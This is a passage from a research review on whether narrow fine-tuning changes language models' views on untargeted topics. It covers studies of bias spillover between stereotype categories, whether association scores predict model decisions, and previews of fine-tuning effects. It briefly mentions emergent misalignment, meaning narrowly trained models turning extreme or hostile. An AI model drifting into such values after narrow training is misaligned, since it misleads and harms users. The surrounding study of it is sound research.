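The direct test would train a model to answer in African American English and then look for changes in its values. Nobody appears to have published one. *megasilverfist's Shortform* (2025) describes plans for such an experiment and for another on autistic styles of speech. One question was whether the model would also change culturally, for example by recommending more Tyler Perry films. In a comment under Woodruff's post, megasilverfist reported having run the dialect experiment and promised results. A later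 analysis by megasilverfist classes a model trained on the dialect as aligned, so it presumably did not become hostile, but its opinions or recommendations may still have changed.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If training strengthens a general signal of badness and the model represents the dialect as improper, the model's answers should become more harmful. If the model infers a speaker, it should express opinions it associates with Black Americans. Those opinions could be a caricature, given how old the stereotypes in the matched guise study were and how extreme the country-music model became. If style and values are separate enough in the model, only the wording of its answers will change.

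A good version of the experiment would have speakers of the dialect rewrite ordinary answers about cooking or car repair, since both automatic translations above had problems. One control model would be trained on the original answers, and another on answers in an equally informal style that people don't look down on, to separate the effect of the dialect from that of informality. If the judge model marks down the dialect, the scores would show a change in values even if there were none. Forced-choice questions would avoid this problem. For open answers, human speakers of the dialect could do the scoring, or translate the answers into standard English before a model scores them.

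## When correcting one stereotype changes others

Developers often train or edit a model to remove one stereotype, such as the link between nursing and women. The standard tests cover many social groups, so a researcher can correct a model on gender and see whether its answers about race or religion also change. Studies from 2025 and 2026 reach different conclusions about whether the untargeted stereotypes get better or worse, partly because they measure different things.

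### Fine-tuning on questions about gender

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on questions about men and women from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark on social bias. In one question, parents are comparing a preschool that has a male teacher with one that has a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good preschool teacher. This version is *ambiguous*, so the right answer is "Not answerable". The unambiguous version adds that the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so the right answer is the man.

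The method was *Direct Preference Optimization*, a form of fine-tuning in which each example has a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. Training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) ÷ π₀(w)) − log(π(l) ÷ π₀(l))]),

where π is a probability from the model in training, π₀ is the same probability from the original model, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β (here 0.1) sets the strength. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Each question has two wrong answers, so 3,847 questions gave 7,694 examples. On the ambiguous half, the models learned to prefer "Not answerable" to naming anyone. On the other half, they learned to name the right person. Neither lesson is specific to gender.

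Overall accuracy rose on every attribute in all three models. The ambiguous questions alone look different. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points for six of the groups of questions, with ambiguous questions first and unambiguous ones second:

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (kept out of training) | +10.8 / +29.6 | +19.8 / +10.6 | +0.6 / +8.1 |
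| Race and ethnicity | +6.6 / +25.5 | +11.6 / +3.5 | +1.5 / +1.3 |
| Transgender people | +4.4 / +23.4 | +3.9 / +19.0 | +0.7 / +3.2 |
| Disability | +2.2 / +26.7 | −4.0 / +9.1 | +4.2 / +4.9 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 / +33.2 | −5.6 / +12.6 | −0.2 / +7.4 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 / +25.1 | −14.3 / +20.3 | −2.4 / +8.8 |

(For Qwen, the ambiguous figures for transgender people and sexual orientation are worked out from the overall and unambiguous scores, because the printed ones contradict them.)

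Accuracy on ambiguous questions about appearance fell significantly in every model. In Llama, it also fell significantly for disability and sexual orientation.

### What the fall in accuracy means

A model gets an ambiguous question wrong only when it names someone instead of abstaining. Llama named someone in 42% of the ambiguous questions about appearance before training and 57% afterwards. Added caution doesn't explain this increase, because it would have made the model abstain more on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. General damage to the model doesn't fit the results either, since accuracy on unambiguous questions rose for every attribute.

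Before training, each model's lowest score on unambiguous questions was for appearance. Paraschou and colleagues suggest that such low scores occur because models are too cautious and refuse to answer even when the text justifies an answer. If so, the models were most reluctant to judge people in questions about appearance, and training on gender made them somewhat less reluctant, whether or not the text gave a reason to name someone. This loosening would not require an association between gender and appearance.

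The gains don't follow how close the questions are in meaning to the training data either. Questions about transgender people are the closest, but among ambiguous questions, all three models improved more on those about race.

Paraschou and colleagues call the declines "bias spillover", but they measured only accuracy, not which person the models named. Suppose a model names someone in 10 of 100 ambiguous questions, and always picks the person the stereotype suggests. After training, it names someone in 20 and picks that person half the time. Its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, but it still gives 10 stereotyped answers and no longer leans towards the stereotype. BBQ's separate bias score would show this, but the study doesn't report it. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmark, so some of the improvement on other groups may come from learning how BBQ questions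 work.

### Editing models without ordinary fine-tuning

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried to correct stereotypes about gender, race, religion and professions in ten models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used four techniques, none of which is ordinary fine-tuning, although one of them, BiasEdit, does change the model's weights. For the two geometric techniques, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then subtracted it.

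| Technique | What it changes | Runs in which the targeted stereotype weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | Activity in the second-to-last layer | 35% |
| Activation patching | Activity in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompt debiasing | The prompt, through an added instruction | 45% |
| BiasEdit | Weights in the second-to-last layer, using small editor networks | 72.5% |

A technique with no systematic effect would weaken the stereotype in about half the runs, so only BiasEdit did better than chance.

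The test was StereoSet. One item begins "My neighbor is Hispanic" and offers a stereotyped continuation, one that contradicts the stereotype, and an irrelevant one about dogs' tails. The *stereotype score* (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped continuation a higher probability than the contradicting one, so 50 is ideal. The *language modelling score* (LMS) is the percentage on which it gives at least one sensible continuation a higher probability than the irrelevant one. A combined score rewards both:

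ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) ÷ 50.

The targeted category's ICAT score improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 runs. Each run also produced three scores for untargeted categories, and 31.5% of those 480 scores got significantly worse. The 31.5% includes runs in which the correction failed, and Chand and colleagues don't report how often successful corrections worsened scores in other categories. However, their plot of all the runs shows a dense cluster in which the targeted stereotype weakened and others strengthened.

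A lower ICAT can also mean a less coherent model rather than a more prejudiced one. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72. If an edit reduces these to 70 and 55, the stereotype weakens but ICAT falls to 63. The results for professions suggest this kind of damage, because their ICAT fell by about as much when the researchers targeted professions (3.16 points on average) as when they targeted race (3.20). A specific link between race and professions wouldn't explain the drop from targeting professions directly.

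Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest declines among the untargeted categories. Chand and colleagues suggest that Western text ties religion closely to gender roles, ethnicity and particular jobs. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the test has only 78 items on religion. One changed answer therefore moves the religion stereotype score by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 for race, which has 976 items. Gender, which has the second-fewest items, also had the second-largest swings. Showing that religion is unusually closely linked to the other categories would take a test with more items on religion.

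### Corrections that helped other groups

In August 2026, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, reported mostly beneficial spillover from fine-tuning on gender and race. They first had each model fill in blanks, such as the likely gender of a long-haul truck driver. From the answers they built sets of sentences that were identical except for the word for a group, and fine-tuned the model to make the same predictions for every sentence in a set:

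loss = average of D(pᵢ, p̄) over the sentences in the set,

where pᵢ is the model's prediction for one sentence, p̄ is the average prediction for the set, and D measures how far apart the two are, as in the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose a model completes a sentence about a woman in a hospital with "nurse" 80% of the time and "doctor" 20%, and reverses these figures for a man. The average is 50% for each job, and the loss is 0.19. It falls to zero once the two predictions match, whatever they are.

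They then tested seven untargeted categories on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences about different groups. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so 50 is again ideal. The detailed results cover five small models that fill in missing words, three in English and two in French. Of the 35 scores for untargeted categories, 26 moved closer to 50 and 9 moved away. Here are the average distances from 50 across the five models:

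| Untargeted category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 17.3 | 10.2 |
| Sexual orientation | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Disability | 14.9 | 12.8 |
| Socioeconomic status | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| Age | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| Nationality | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Physical appearance | 7.6 | 8.1 |

The score for religion moved closer to 50 in all five models, but individual results were erratic. TinyBERT's score for sexual orientation rose from 48 to 65, and CamemBERT's score for disability rose from 62 to 77.

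The improvement is hard to interpret because a model that chose at random would also score 50. The models' scores on general language tests barely changed (BERT's average went from 79.2 to 79.1), which is evidence against serious damage. But the researchers trained these small models again on each language task before testing them, which could have repaired some of the damage.

A newer model also became less biased about groups outside its training data. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to work through stereotyped statements in three steps, for example by recognising the stereotype, explaining what is wrong with it and replacing it with a fairer judgement. In one experiment the training covered only gender, and bias on other dimensions fell by up to 14.8%. They acknowledge that the model may simply have become better at producing output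 that scores well on benchmarks.

### Why some studies find harm and others improvement

The effect on other stereotypes probably depends most on the content of the correction. A model can reduce the loss used by Lan and colleagues by paying less attention to any word for a social group, which would also weaken stereotypes about religion or age. The three steps used by Raj and colleagues apply to any group. Subtracting the difference between "he" and "she" is specific to gender, so any effect on religious stereotypes is a side effect that could strengthen or weaken them.

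Two other studies fit this explanation. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems, to find neurons that help a model recognise prejudice. They then amplified these neurons while the model ran, without fine-tuning it. Amplifying neurons found with questions about one type of bias also reduced other types. *Open-DeBias* (2025) describes training *adapters*, small sets of extra weights, on five categories of bias. The adapted models outperformed the comparison models across a broad range of categories they had not been trained on.

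BiasEdit is harder to explain this way. Its training also pushes a model to treat a stereotype and its opposite equally, yet its results varied more than those of the other three techniques. The edit changes only one layer, close to the output, which may limit the model's ability to learn a general tendency.

Depending on the scoring, the same damage to a model could also count as an improvement in one study and as harm in another. If an edit makes a model's choices more random, its CrowS-Pairs score moves towards the ideal of 50, but the loss of coherence lowers its ICAT score. Scoring can't explain every difference between studies, though, since Pan and colleagues also used ICAT and found improvements across dimensions.

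How far a score starts from the ideal of 50 also matters. A score of 71 can improve a lot, but almost any change makes a score of 51 worse. In the results of Lan and colleagues, religion started furthest from 50 and improved most, while nationality and appearance started closest and got slightly worse.

### Testing whether associations are responsible

Chand and colleagues attribute harmful spillover to the entanglement of social categories inside the model, while Lan and colleagues attribute beneficial spillover to correlations between biases. Neither group measured these links before making its corrections. Shared features could produce either kind of spillover, so explaining the results after the fact gives only weak support to premise 2. A real test requires predicting which categories will change and in which direction.

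Models may also link the categories only because they learn to treat them all as sensitive. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) reports that the directions for gender bias and racial bias had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the chat model, far higher than in the base model. Steering with the racial direction also brought out gender and religious bias. The base model had already learned its cultural associations from text, so the extra similarity probably comes from later training, which teaches a model to respond to many sensitive subjects the same way.

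A control for general damage would apply an equally large but irrelevant edit. *CogBias* (2026) includes such a control, although it studies errors of reasoning and not stereotypes. Steering against one family of errors also reduced others. A comparison with directions at right angles to the learned ones suggested that this came from disturbing the model in general rather than from a shared cause. Chand and colleagues had no such control, so they can't rule out that subtracting a random direction would have done as much harm as subtracting the one for gender.

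The most direct test of measured links comes from image generators. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, estimated the effect of correcting one bias on another before making any correction. To predict what more ethnic variety would do to the gender balance among athletes, they generated pictures of athletes from each ethnic group, pooled them in equal numbers and counted the men and women. Their measure is

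sensitivity = distance from an even split before pooling − distance after pooling,

where the distance runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a completely one-sided one. If 60% of the original athletes were men and 80% of the pooled ones were, the distance would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and the sensitivity would be −0.4. One generator did score −0.40 on this test, because it drew South Asian athletes mostly as men.

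Across 26 occupations, these estimates correlated at 0.65 on average with the results of a separate correction method. The correlation was 0.95 with a method that used similar prompts to the estimates, which Shukla and colleagues consider unsurprising. So in image generators, a measured association can predict the size and direction of spillover. But the mechanism is simpler than in fine-tuning. A request for more South Asian athletes brings in whatever the generator already associates with them, whereas the training that Lan and colleagues or Paraschou and colleagues used could change a model's associations.

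## Do association scores predict what a model does?

An association test helps an auditor only if its scores predict behaviour. *Predictive validity* is how well a test's scores predict behaviour measured separately. Premise 4 requires scores from the original model to predict the behaviour of the fine-tuned one. This is harder than predicting behaviour in the same person or model, which is what most studies have tested. Even in those studies, the results range from a strong link to none.

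### The evidence from people

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the IAT predicts behaviour, such as whom people hire or choose to sit next to. Much of the argument is over meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Greenwald and colleagues, who include the test's inventors, concluded from a 2009 meta-analysis that IAT scores predicted behaviour modestly and, on racial topics, better than stated attitudes did. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) found a weaker link for race and ethnicity and no advantage over questionnaires.

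Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, again found a small average link between test scores and behavior, though its size varied a great deal from study to study. They thought it more useful to ask "under what conditions the two are more or less highly correlated", and *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* quotes this view with approval.

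These results are all correlations, but fine-tuning raises the question of whether behaviour changes when an association does. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, pooled experiments that tried to change people's scores. Many procedures changed the scores, usually only slightly, but those changes did not account for changes in behaviour. Most of the procedures were short, so a longer one might have done more. Still, this is the closest human evidence on premise 3, and it counts against the argument.

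### How noise hides a link

A weak correlation can also come from poor measurement. The *reliability* of a test is how closely its scores agree with a second measurement of the same thing. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists three ways to check it in a language model: repeat the test, reword it, or see whether its items agree with one another. Unreliable scores shrink a correlation, an effect called *attenuation*:

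observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome).

Suppose the true correlation between an association and a decision is 0.5, the test has a reliability of 0.6, and the measure of decisions has a reliability of 0.7. The researcher will see about

0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.32.

Noise lowers the measured correlation from 0.5 to 0.32, so the association appears to account for about 10% of the variation in decisions when it really accounts for 25%. The noise also makes the link harder to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.5 at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 30 models or topics. For a correlation of 0.32, the researcher needs just over 70.

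These reliabilities are invented, but low ones do occur. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, scored ten open models on 362 stereotype items, then reworded them, mostly by machine-translating them into another language and back. An item's score correlated at only 0.48 with the score of its reworded version. Even with a perfectly measured outcome, a test that unreliable would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to an observed correlation of 0.35. The problem isn't universal, since rewording items within Hindi or Spanish gave correlations of 0.84 and 0.82.

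Attenuation from measurement error can't explain every null result, however. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.07 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.11, which is still close to zero.

### Vector tests and the programs built on them

Computer scientists first tested whether association scores predict behavior using word vectors. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2020) compared WEAT scores with the errors of programs that used the vectors, checking, for instance, whether a program caught true cases equally often for each group. The correlation was positive only in very restricted settings, and in many cases it was negative or absent. The paper advised researchers to stop relying on the WEAT to measure bias in models, but still recommended it for studying human texts.

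One objection is that the WEAT and the programs were measuring different biases, since a test about careers has no obvious bearing on a program that detects hate speech. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests themselves. The correlations became moderate to high for programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, but there was still little or no correlation for hate speech detection. Even where the correlation was strong, the WEAT could be misleading, because programs using vectors that scored 0 still had an accuracy gap of around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

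*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that the correlation between a model's internal bias and its behaviour can depend on the dataset used to measure that bias. An earlier study had found strong correlations between a measure of bias inside a model and the model's behaviour on a task, but it had taken both measurements on the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* took the internal measurement on a different dataset, the correlation fell to almost zero (r² = 0.025).

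In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared association scores with measures of behavior in 19 models whose word vectors change with the sentence. The two did not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for mismatched measures and noise in the test data. The ​choice of association test also matters. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five models to classify biographies. Bias in the classifications correlated strongly with one variant of the WEAT and much less with CrowS-Pairs, though five models are very few for such a comparison.

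### Does a pretrained model's bias survive fine-tuning?

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, came closest to testing premise 4. They used the term *bias transfer hypothesis* for the idea that stereotypes from pretraining carry over into a fine-tuned model's behaviour. They changed the pretrained model's associations and checked whether its behaviour after fine-tuning changed too, rather than only correlating the two.

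The model was RoBERTa, which researchers usually fine-tune to sort texts into categories. One task was to work out a person's occupation from an online biography, with 28 occupations, more than 400,000 biographies and all the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, the researchers scored how strongly RoBERTa linked each occupation with women:

association = log(p(she) ÷ π(she)) − log(p(he) ÷ π(he)).

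Here p(she) is the probability of a sentence such as "she is a surgeon", and π(she) is the probability of the same sentence with the occupation hidden. Dividing by π removes the model's general preference for one pronoun. After fine-tuning, they computed

bias = share of women in the occupation whom the model classifies correctly ÷ share of men whom it classifies correctly.

If the model recognised 60% of female surgeons and 78% of male ones, for example, the ratio would be 0.77.

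The initial results seemed to support the hypothesis. Across occupations, the association before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.43 with the bias afterwards. The other task was to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. For this task, the researchers measured how negatively RoBERTa completed sentences about groups such as gay people or Muslims. That score had a correlation of 0.59 with how often the fine-tuned model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned the group.

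They then interfered with the pretrained model in three ways:

- They replaced its weights with random ones, so that it had no pretraining at all.
- They added random noise to its word vectors.
- They subtracted a gender direction from its word vectors, at strengths ranging from mild to extreme.

The biographies model ended up with almost the same biases in every version. Without any pretraining, its biases across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary version. With the gender direction subtracted at 50 times the standard strength, the correlation was 0.96. At every correction strength, the model remained 1.3 times as likely to classify a male surgeon correctly as a female one. On the toxicity task, random weights or noise modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", stayed the same or grew.

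The researchers attribute the original correlation to the culture that shaped both sets of text. Wikipedia and online biographies both contain more male surgeons than female ones, so a model can learn the link from either. A regression that included both sources supported this explanation. Weakening the pretrained association by 0.3, about as much as the correction did for nurses, corresponded to a change of only 0.5% in the bias ratio. A 10% rise in the share of women among an occupation's biographies corresponded to a 6.5% change.

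Balancing the fine-tuning data should reduce bias if the data are the cause, but it didn't when Steed and colleagues tried it. They removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, and the biases before and after correlated at 0.94. They suggest that the counts are only a proxy, because deleting some biographies doesn't change how the remaining ones describe people. Changing the data sometimes altered the behaviour of a model without pretraining, so pretraining apparently makes a model harder to correct this way, even though it isn't the main source of the bias.

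*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) used a different method and found more carry-over. The researchers reduced a model's bias by fine-tuning it on one task, then fine-tuned it again on another, and some of the reduction lasted. Steed and colleagues see no conflict between the two results, since both suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

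The null result does not refute premise 4, because the fine-tuning data in Steed's study covered what the researchers tested. The model learned what a surgeon's biography looks like from hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies, so the association from pretraining had little effect. In spillover, the fine-tuning data don't cover the topic being tested. For example, a hundred chats about country music contain nothing about prison sentences, so whatever the model writes about prison sentences has to draw on pretraining.

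Confounding is a more lasting problem. To rule it out, a researcher who found a correlation of 0.43 between associations and spillover would also need to change the associations and check whether the spillover changed with them.

### Predicting ratings

Hodel and colleagues recently found a much stronger correlation in a text-generating model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used RPAM, their measure based on next-word probabilities, to score the pleasantness of 398 words in the model. They also had the model rate the same words from one to five, as people had done in a 1980s study. The RPAM scores and the model's ratings correlated at 0.73.

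However, the test and the outcome both concern the pleasantness of the same words, most of which have nothing to do with social groups. By the distinctions used earlier, rating "sunrise" as pleasant is evidence of an association and is hardly a decision. Human ratings also predicted the model's ratings better than RPAM did, with a correlation of 0.89. For ordinary words, an auditor could therefore have used a published list of human ratings instead of the model's probabilities. RPAM would be more useful where the model's associations differ from people's, which this comparison can't test.

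Hodel and colleagues also compared RPAM scores with how models classified film reviews as positive or negative. They used the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which guessing would get 0.5. RPAM scored 0.74 for Mistral-7B and 0.92 for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. The researchers took both the RPAM scores and the classifications from the fine-tuned GPT-2, so this result doesn't test premise 4. That would require RPAM scores from before the fine-tuning.

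### Predicting decisions

To predict something closer to a decision, Bai and colleagues wrote a choice to match the word association test for each of their 21 stereotypes. For example, if the test paired Julia and Ben with words about weddings and offices, the model had to choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. The eight models made choices that disadvantaged the stereotyped group more often than chance for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in the word association test.

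To link the two, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt, many times over. A logistic regression gave a coefficient of 0.986 for the association score, which means that each increase of 1 in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by e^0.986, or 2.68. If the odds are even at a score of 0, this is what the model predicts:

| Association score | Odds of a discriminatory choice | Probability |
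|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.43 (the school subjects example) | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 (every word follows the stereotype) | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |

That is a substantial effect, and the association scores predicted decisions better than scores from word vectors did. But the result is hard to interpret because both tasks were in one prompt. When a model that has just written "Ben" beside "management" assigns the workshops, its earlier answer is still in its context. Bai and colleagues paired the tasks because studies of people compare each person's test score with the same person's behaviour, and the nearest equivalent to one person was one run of a model. Across models, larger ones had higher association scores than smaller ones, but their decisions were no more biased.

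Most of GPT-4's bias disappeared when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. When the model had to choose between two people, it had to give one of them the better post, and the stereotype was the only basis for choosing in these prompts.

### Strong associations and even-handed decisions

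*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight current models on decisions where the prompt did contain relevant evidence. It used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background to people in Santiago. In the association test, models divided 100 points among possible universities or types of school for a person with a given surname. In the decision test, they scored applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. Each of the 192 profiles appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name, while everything else stayed the same.

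The association column below gives the extra points for high-status outcomes that elite surnames received compared with common ones. The decision column gives the extra score for elite surnames, in standard deviations:

| Model | Association | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.05 |
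| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.03 |

The model with the largest effect on decisions, which was still small, had one of the weakest associations. Across the eight models, the correlation between association strength and effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.59 to 0.79, so this figure is almost uninformative. Abdullah X also matched elite surnames with common ones. Across the 80 combinations of surname pair and model, the correlation was 0.07, with a narrower interval of about −0.16 to 0.28 if the combinations are independent.

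The correlation is near zero largely because there was little unequal treatment for the association test to predict. Abdullah X ran *equivalence tests*, which check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a threshold set in advance, here 0.10 standard deviations, up to which a difference is too small to matter. Five of the eight models passed, including the three with the strongest associations, so an auditor relying on the association test would have flagged models that treated the applicants alike.

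These models associated the surnames with status but apparently did not use the association. Four of them made no guesses about a person's status when the prompt allowed them to decline, including GPT-5.4 Mini, whose result in the forced version was 40.8 points. A forced test can therefore reveal an association that would not otherwise appear in a model's answers.

Abdullah X planned to repeat the runs and try an English version, but abandoned both because spending had reached $7.10, over a preset limit of $6.75, so the scores' reliability is unknown. Most of the decision prompts also gave explicit weights for each kind of evidence, which left little room for a surname to affect the decision, but removing the weights did not produce a significant advantage for elite surnames. The models may still discriminate in closer calls, such as the choices between two people that Bai and colleagues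 studied.

Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores whenever a name was visible, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. No association with status would predict a drop for all three groups, so an auditor would find it only by testing the model's decisions.

### Too few models and too little variation

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tested whether models that associate altruism with good things also make altruistic choices. A pilot with 8 models found a correlation of −0.63, which suggested that models with more altruistic associations behaved more selfishly. With 24 models, the correlation was 0.22 (p = 0.29). The pilot result was misleading because the sample was so small. By the standard formula, its 95% interval ran from −0.92 to 0.13, which included weak positive correlations. The interval for the full sample still runs from −0.19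 to 0.57.

The association test itself may also be at fault. Models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "other-interest" and "self-interest", which is nearly a vocabulary test. Andric acknowledges that it measures the meanings of words, not unconscious attitudes. The average score was 0.87 out of 1, and 42% of the models scored above 0.9. With so many models near the maximum, the score can't separate them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Nemo both scored 0.96, yet Claude chose the altruistic option 85% of the time and Mistral Nemo 48%.

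The models' self-reported altruism predicted their choices slightly better, but the correlation of 0.36 was also not significant with 24 models. The models also overstated their altruism, with an average self-rating equivalent to 78% altruistic, compared with 66% in their choices.

### When self-reports predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, studied why some self-reports predict behaviour and others don't. In people, broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with any particular behaviour, while stated intentions about that behaviour correlate at about 0.47. The researchers gave 11 models questionnaires about both traits and intentions. A trait item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, and an intention item whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in the card game that follows.

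The models then did four tasks, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The researchers varied the settings and instructions about 54 times per model and calculated correlations within each model. These are the averages for the specific questionnaires:

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to other people's opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
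| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped word sorting | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The broad questionnaire predicted almost nothing, even within one conversation, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the first three tasks. Specific questions predicted behaviour much better, but they predicted giving in to others only while the questionnaire was still in the conversation. The models' self-reports stayed fairly similar from one conversation to the other, but their behaviour did not (a correlation of −0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more consistent but did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour.

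The link between word associations and decisions in GPT-4 may also have been inflated, because both tasks shared a prompt. Repeating the experiment with each task in a separate conversation would show whether it was.

Oddly, the correlations for word sorting were negative. When a model reported a stronger intention to sort without bias, it sorted in a more stereotyped way. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try to suppress a stereotype and fail, which seems a generous reading, because almost any result would fit some finding about people. The stereotyped sorting was very stable, with a correlation of 0.98 between conversations, so unreliable association scores can't explain a weak link with behaviour, at least on that task.

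### Same items, same level

Prediction works best when the test and the outcome concern the same items at the same level. The same items means the same words, people or topics. The same level means comparing, say, one expectation with another, and not an expectation with a decision. The results above line up fairly well on this:

| Study | Items | Level | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodel and colleagues | Same words | Both about pleasantness | 0.73 |
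| *Choose Your Lenses* | Different datasets | Association and task errors | r² = 0.025 |
| Bai and colleagues | Same stereotype, same prompt | Association and choice | Odds multiplied by 2.68 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, specific questions | Same behaviour, same conversation | Intention and behaviour | 0.22 to 0.67 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, broad questions | General traits | Self-description and behaviour | 0.07 at most |
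| Andric | Different words and situations | Association and choice | 0.22 |
| Abdullah X | Same surnames | Association and decision | 0.07 |

The tests in Abdullah X all used the same surnames, but the association scores still did not predict what the models did. The difference in level between the tests seems to have mattered more, along with the evidence in the profiles, which was more informative than a surname.

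Quick, general tests would save an auditor work, but they predict the outcome poorly. A test that closely resembles the outcome predicts it well but saves little work, because the auditor could measure the outcome directly.

Under Premise 4, an association score measured before fine-tuning should predict how the model's recommendations change afterwards. The score measures a link between concepts, such as country music and harsh sentencing, so the prediction has to hold both from associations to recommendations and from before training to after it. Steed and colleagues tested the second step most directly, by altering a model's associations before fine-tuning and checking its behaviour afterwards, but their model was an old classifier and they tested it on the task it had been trained for.

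To test directly whether association scores predict a model's shifts, a researcher could score the original model's association between country music and each of many political topics, fine-tune it on the country fan's answers, and correlate the scores with the shift on each topic. The ten subjects that Graham and colleagues used would be too few, since even an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86. If the measurements were as noisy as in the attenuation example, the researcher would need just over 70 topics. Fine-tuning a second model on equally opinionated answers about vegetables would show whether the topics that shifted most were simply those on which the model's answers change most easily.

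## Predicting the effects of fine-tuning before training

Association tests are one way to forecast spillover. Other methods start from the training examples, and most also use the model before fine-tuning. An association test is worth an auditor's time only if it predicts spillover better than these methods do, not just better than chance. Most of these other methods date from 2026, and researchers have tested them mainly on emergent misalignment.

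### The few-shot preview

To preview a dataset's effects, Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 a system prompt with five question-and-answer pairs drawn at random from the training data. The prompt presented these as the model's own earlier answers and included instructions to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. The researchers then asked the model the same questions they had asked the fine-tuned models, and repeated this with five different draws of examples.

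On new economics questions, the preview came close to the effect of training. It moved by −0.21 where Econ-Right moved by −0.26, and by +0.17 where Econ-Left moved by +0.24. On other subjects, it worked much better for the left-leaning data than for the right-leaning data:

| Subject | Econ-Right, trained | Econ-Right, preview | Econ-Left, trained | Econ-Left, preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
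| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Education | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Health and medicine | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Average of all ten subjects | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

(The figures for the trained models differ slightly from those given earlier because the researchers scored the models more than once.)

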